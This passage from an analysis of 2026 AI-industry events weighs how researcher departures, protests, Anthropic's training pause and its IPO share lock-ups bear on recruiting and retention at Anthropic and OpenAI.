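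Max Schwarzer, OpenAI's vice president of research, did go to Anthropic, and he announced the move within a week of the agreement. He had probably been considering it before then, because a senior researcher rarely finds and accepts a new job in under a week. In his post, quoted in exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026), he writes about hands-on research in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, and says that many of the people he most trusts had already joined Anthropic. He also looks forward to supporting his friends there "at this important time", which may refer to the dispute with the government.

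Many more people protested than left. Nearly 100 OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Hvylya, citing The Atlantic. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and DeepMind filed a court brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They included Jeff Dean, who later left Google for his own start-up.

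One of OpenAI's internal critics, Leo Gao, who works on alignment, accused the company of "window dressing", according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI Takes Pentagon's $200M Contract After Anthropic Blacklisted for Refusing Surveillance Terms* (2026). That coverage does not mention Gao resigning.

The signers plainly thought Anthropic had behaved better than their own employer on an important question, yet nearly all of them seem to have stayed where they were. Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and some signers may have moved quietly later. Someone could check where the named signers work now and compare them with colleagues in similar jobs who didn't sign. So far, the evidence is about 100 signatures and one clearly connected resignation, which suggests that people can admire a rival's conduct without wanting to work there enough to move.

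### November 2026

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety joined other prominent figures in signing a statement that accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it was dangerous. The organisation's press release is titled *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Nolan reports that the next day more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on self-improving AI.

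Public criticism of this kind affects recruiting only if potential recruits believe it. The Center for AI Safety also runs projects that bring people into the field, so its opinion may reach young researchers before they apply anywhere. Anthropic's staff know much more than the signers and may not have learned anything from the statement. Any effect should therefore appear first among applicants, but Anthropic doesn't publish how many people apply.

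On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This was somewhat surprising, because a month earlier Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's prospectus that it would not slow down on its own.

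The pause could in principle be a better test than the dropped pledge, because it should affect safety researchers and capability researchers differently. Safety researchers are likely to welcome it. Some capability researchers will too, but others will lose weeks of work on models they wanted to train or release, and a rival lab could use that to recruit them. If safety staff became more likely to stay and capability staff less likely, it would look much harder to please both groups with one safety programme.

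By December 5, though, only five days had passed since the announcement, hardly enough time for most employees to find another job, let alone update a LinkedIn profile. A count from these weeks would therefore not be evidence about the pause either way.

### Shares that staff can now sell

The stock market listing changed the cost of leaving Anthropic in the same fortnight as the statement and the pause. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the employees' combined stake at a reported $232 billion. That is an average of $44 million for each of about 5,300 people, though early employees will hold far more than recent ones.

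*‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. For someone with the average stake, that 10 percent was worth about $4.4 million, or 11 years of a $400,000 salary. Some had sold shares privately before the listing, but for many this was probably their first chance to sell.

The remaining shares are subject to a lock-up, a rule that stops insiders from selling for a set time. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the schedule from the prospectus. Up to 303 million shares become available on each of December 15 and January 5, and 353 million on each of January 19 and February 2, with much larger releases after the company reports its annual results. These figures include shares held by investors as well as staff.

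A lock-up stops employees from selling shares but leaves them free to resign, so there is little reason to expect a run of resignations after each of these dates. The first release also let former employees sell. Employees who resign do lose their unvested equity. The lock-up dates matter mainly to people who need cash before they can afford to leave, for instance to take a much lower salary at a non-profit such as METR.

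Anthropic's listing makes equity a weaker reason for new recruits to join. To repeat its earlier 18-fold rise, the company's valuation would have to reach about $20 trillion. OpenAI's shares are not yet publicly traded. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about Anthropic's prospectus, gives 2027 as the expected date of OpenAI's listing. Researchers who hope to profit by joining before a listing now have a reason to prefer OpenAI or a start-up.

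Anthropic has tried to find out in interviews which applicants are motivated by money. One applicant told Axios that an interviewer had asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another wrote on an anonymous site for tech workers that they had admitted they would be unhappy, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. Candidates can easily learn what to say, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching, so their answers are weaker evidence of their motives than what those hired do once they can sell their shares.

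The two listings could eventually allow a comparison that the events of 2026 don't. If exits rise by a similar amount after each one, money is probably the main cause. If Anthropic's safety researchers leave at a higher rate than capability researchers who joined at the same time and hold similar stakes, the share price can't easily explain the difference. If people keep moving from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2027, when OpenAI's shares may offer the bigger gain, it will be much harder to argue that they moved for the equity.
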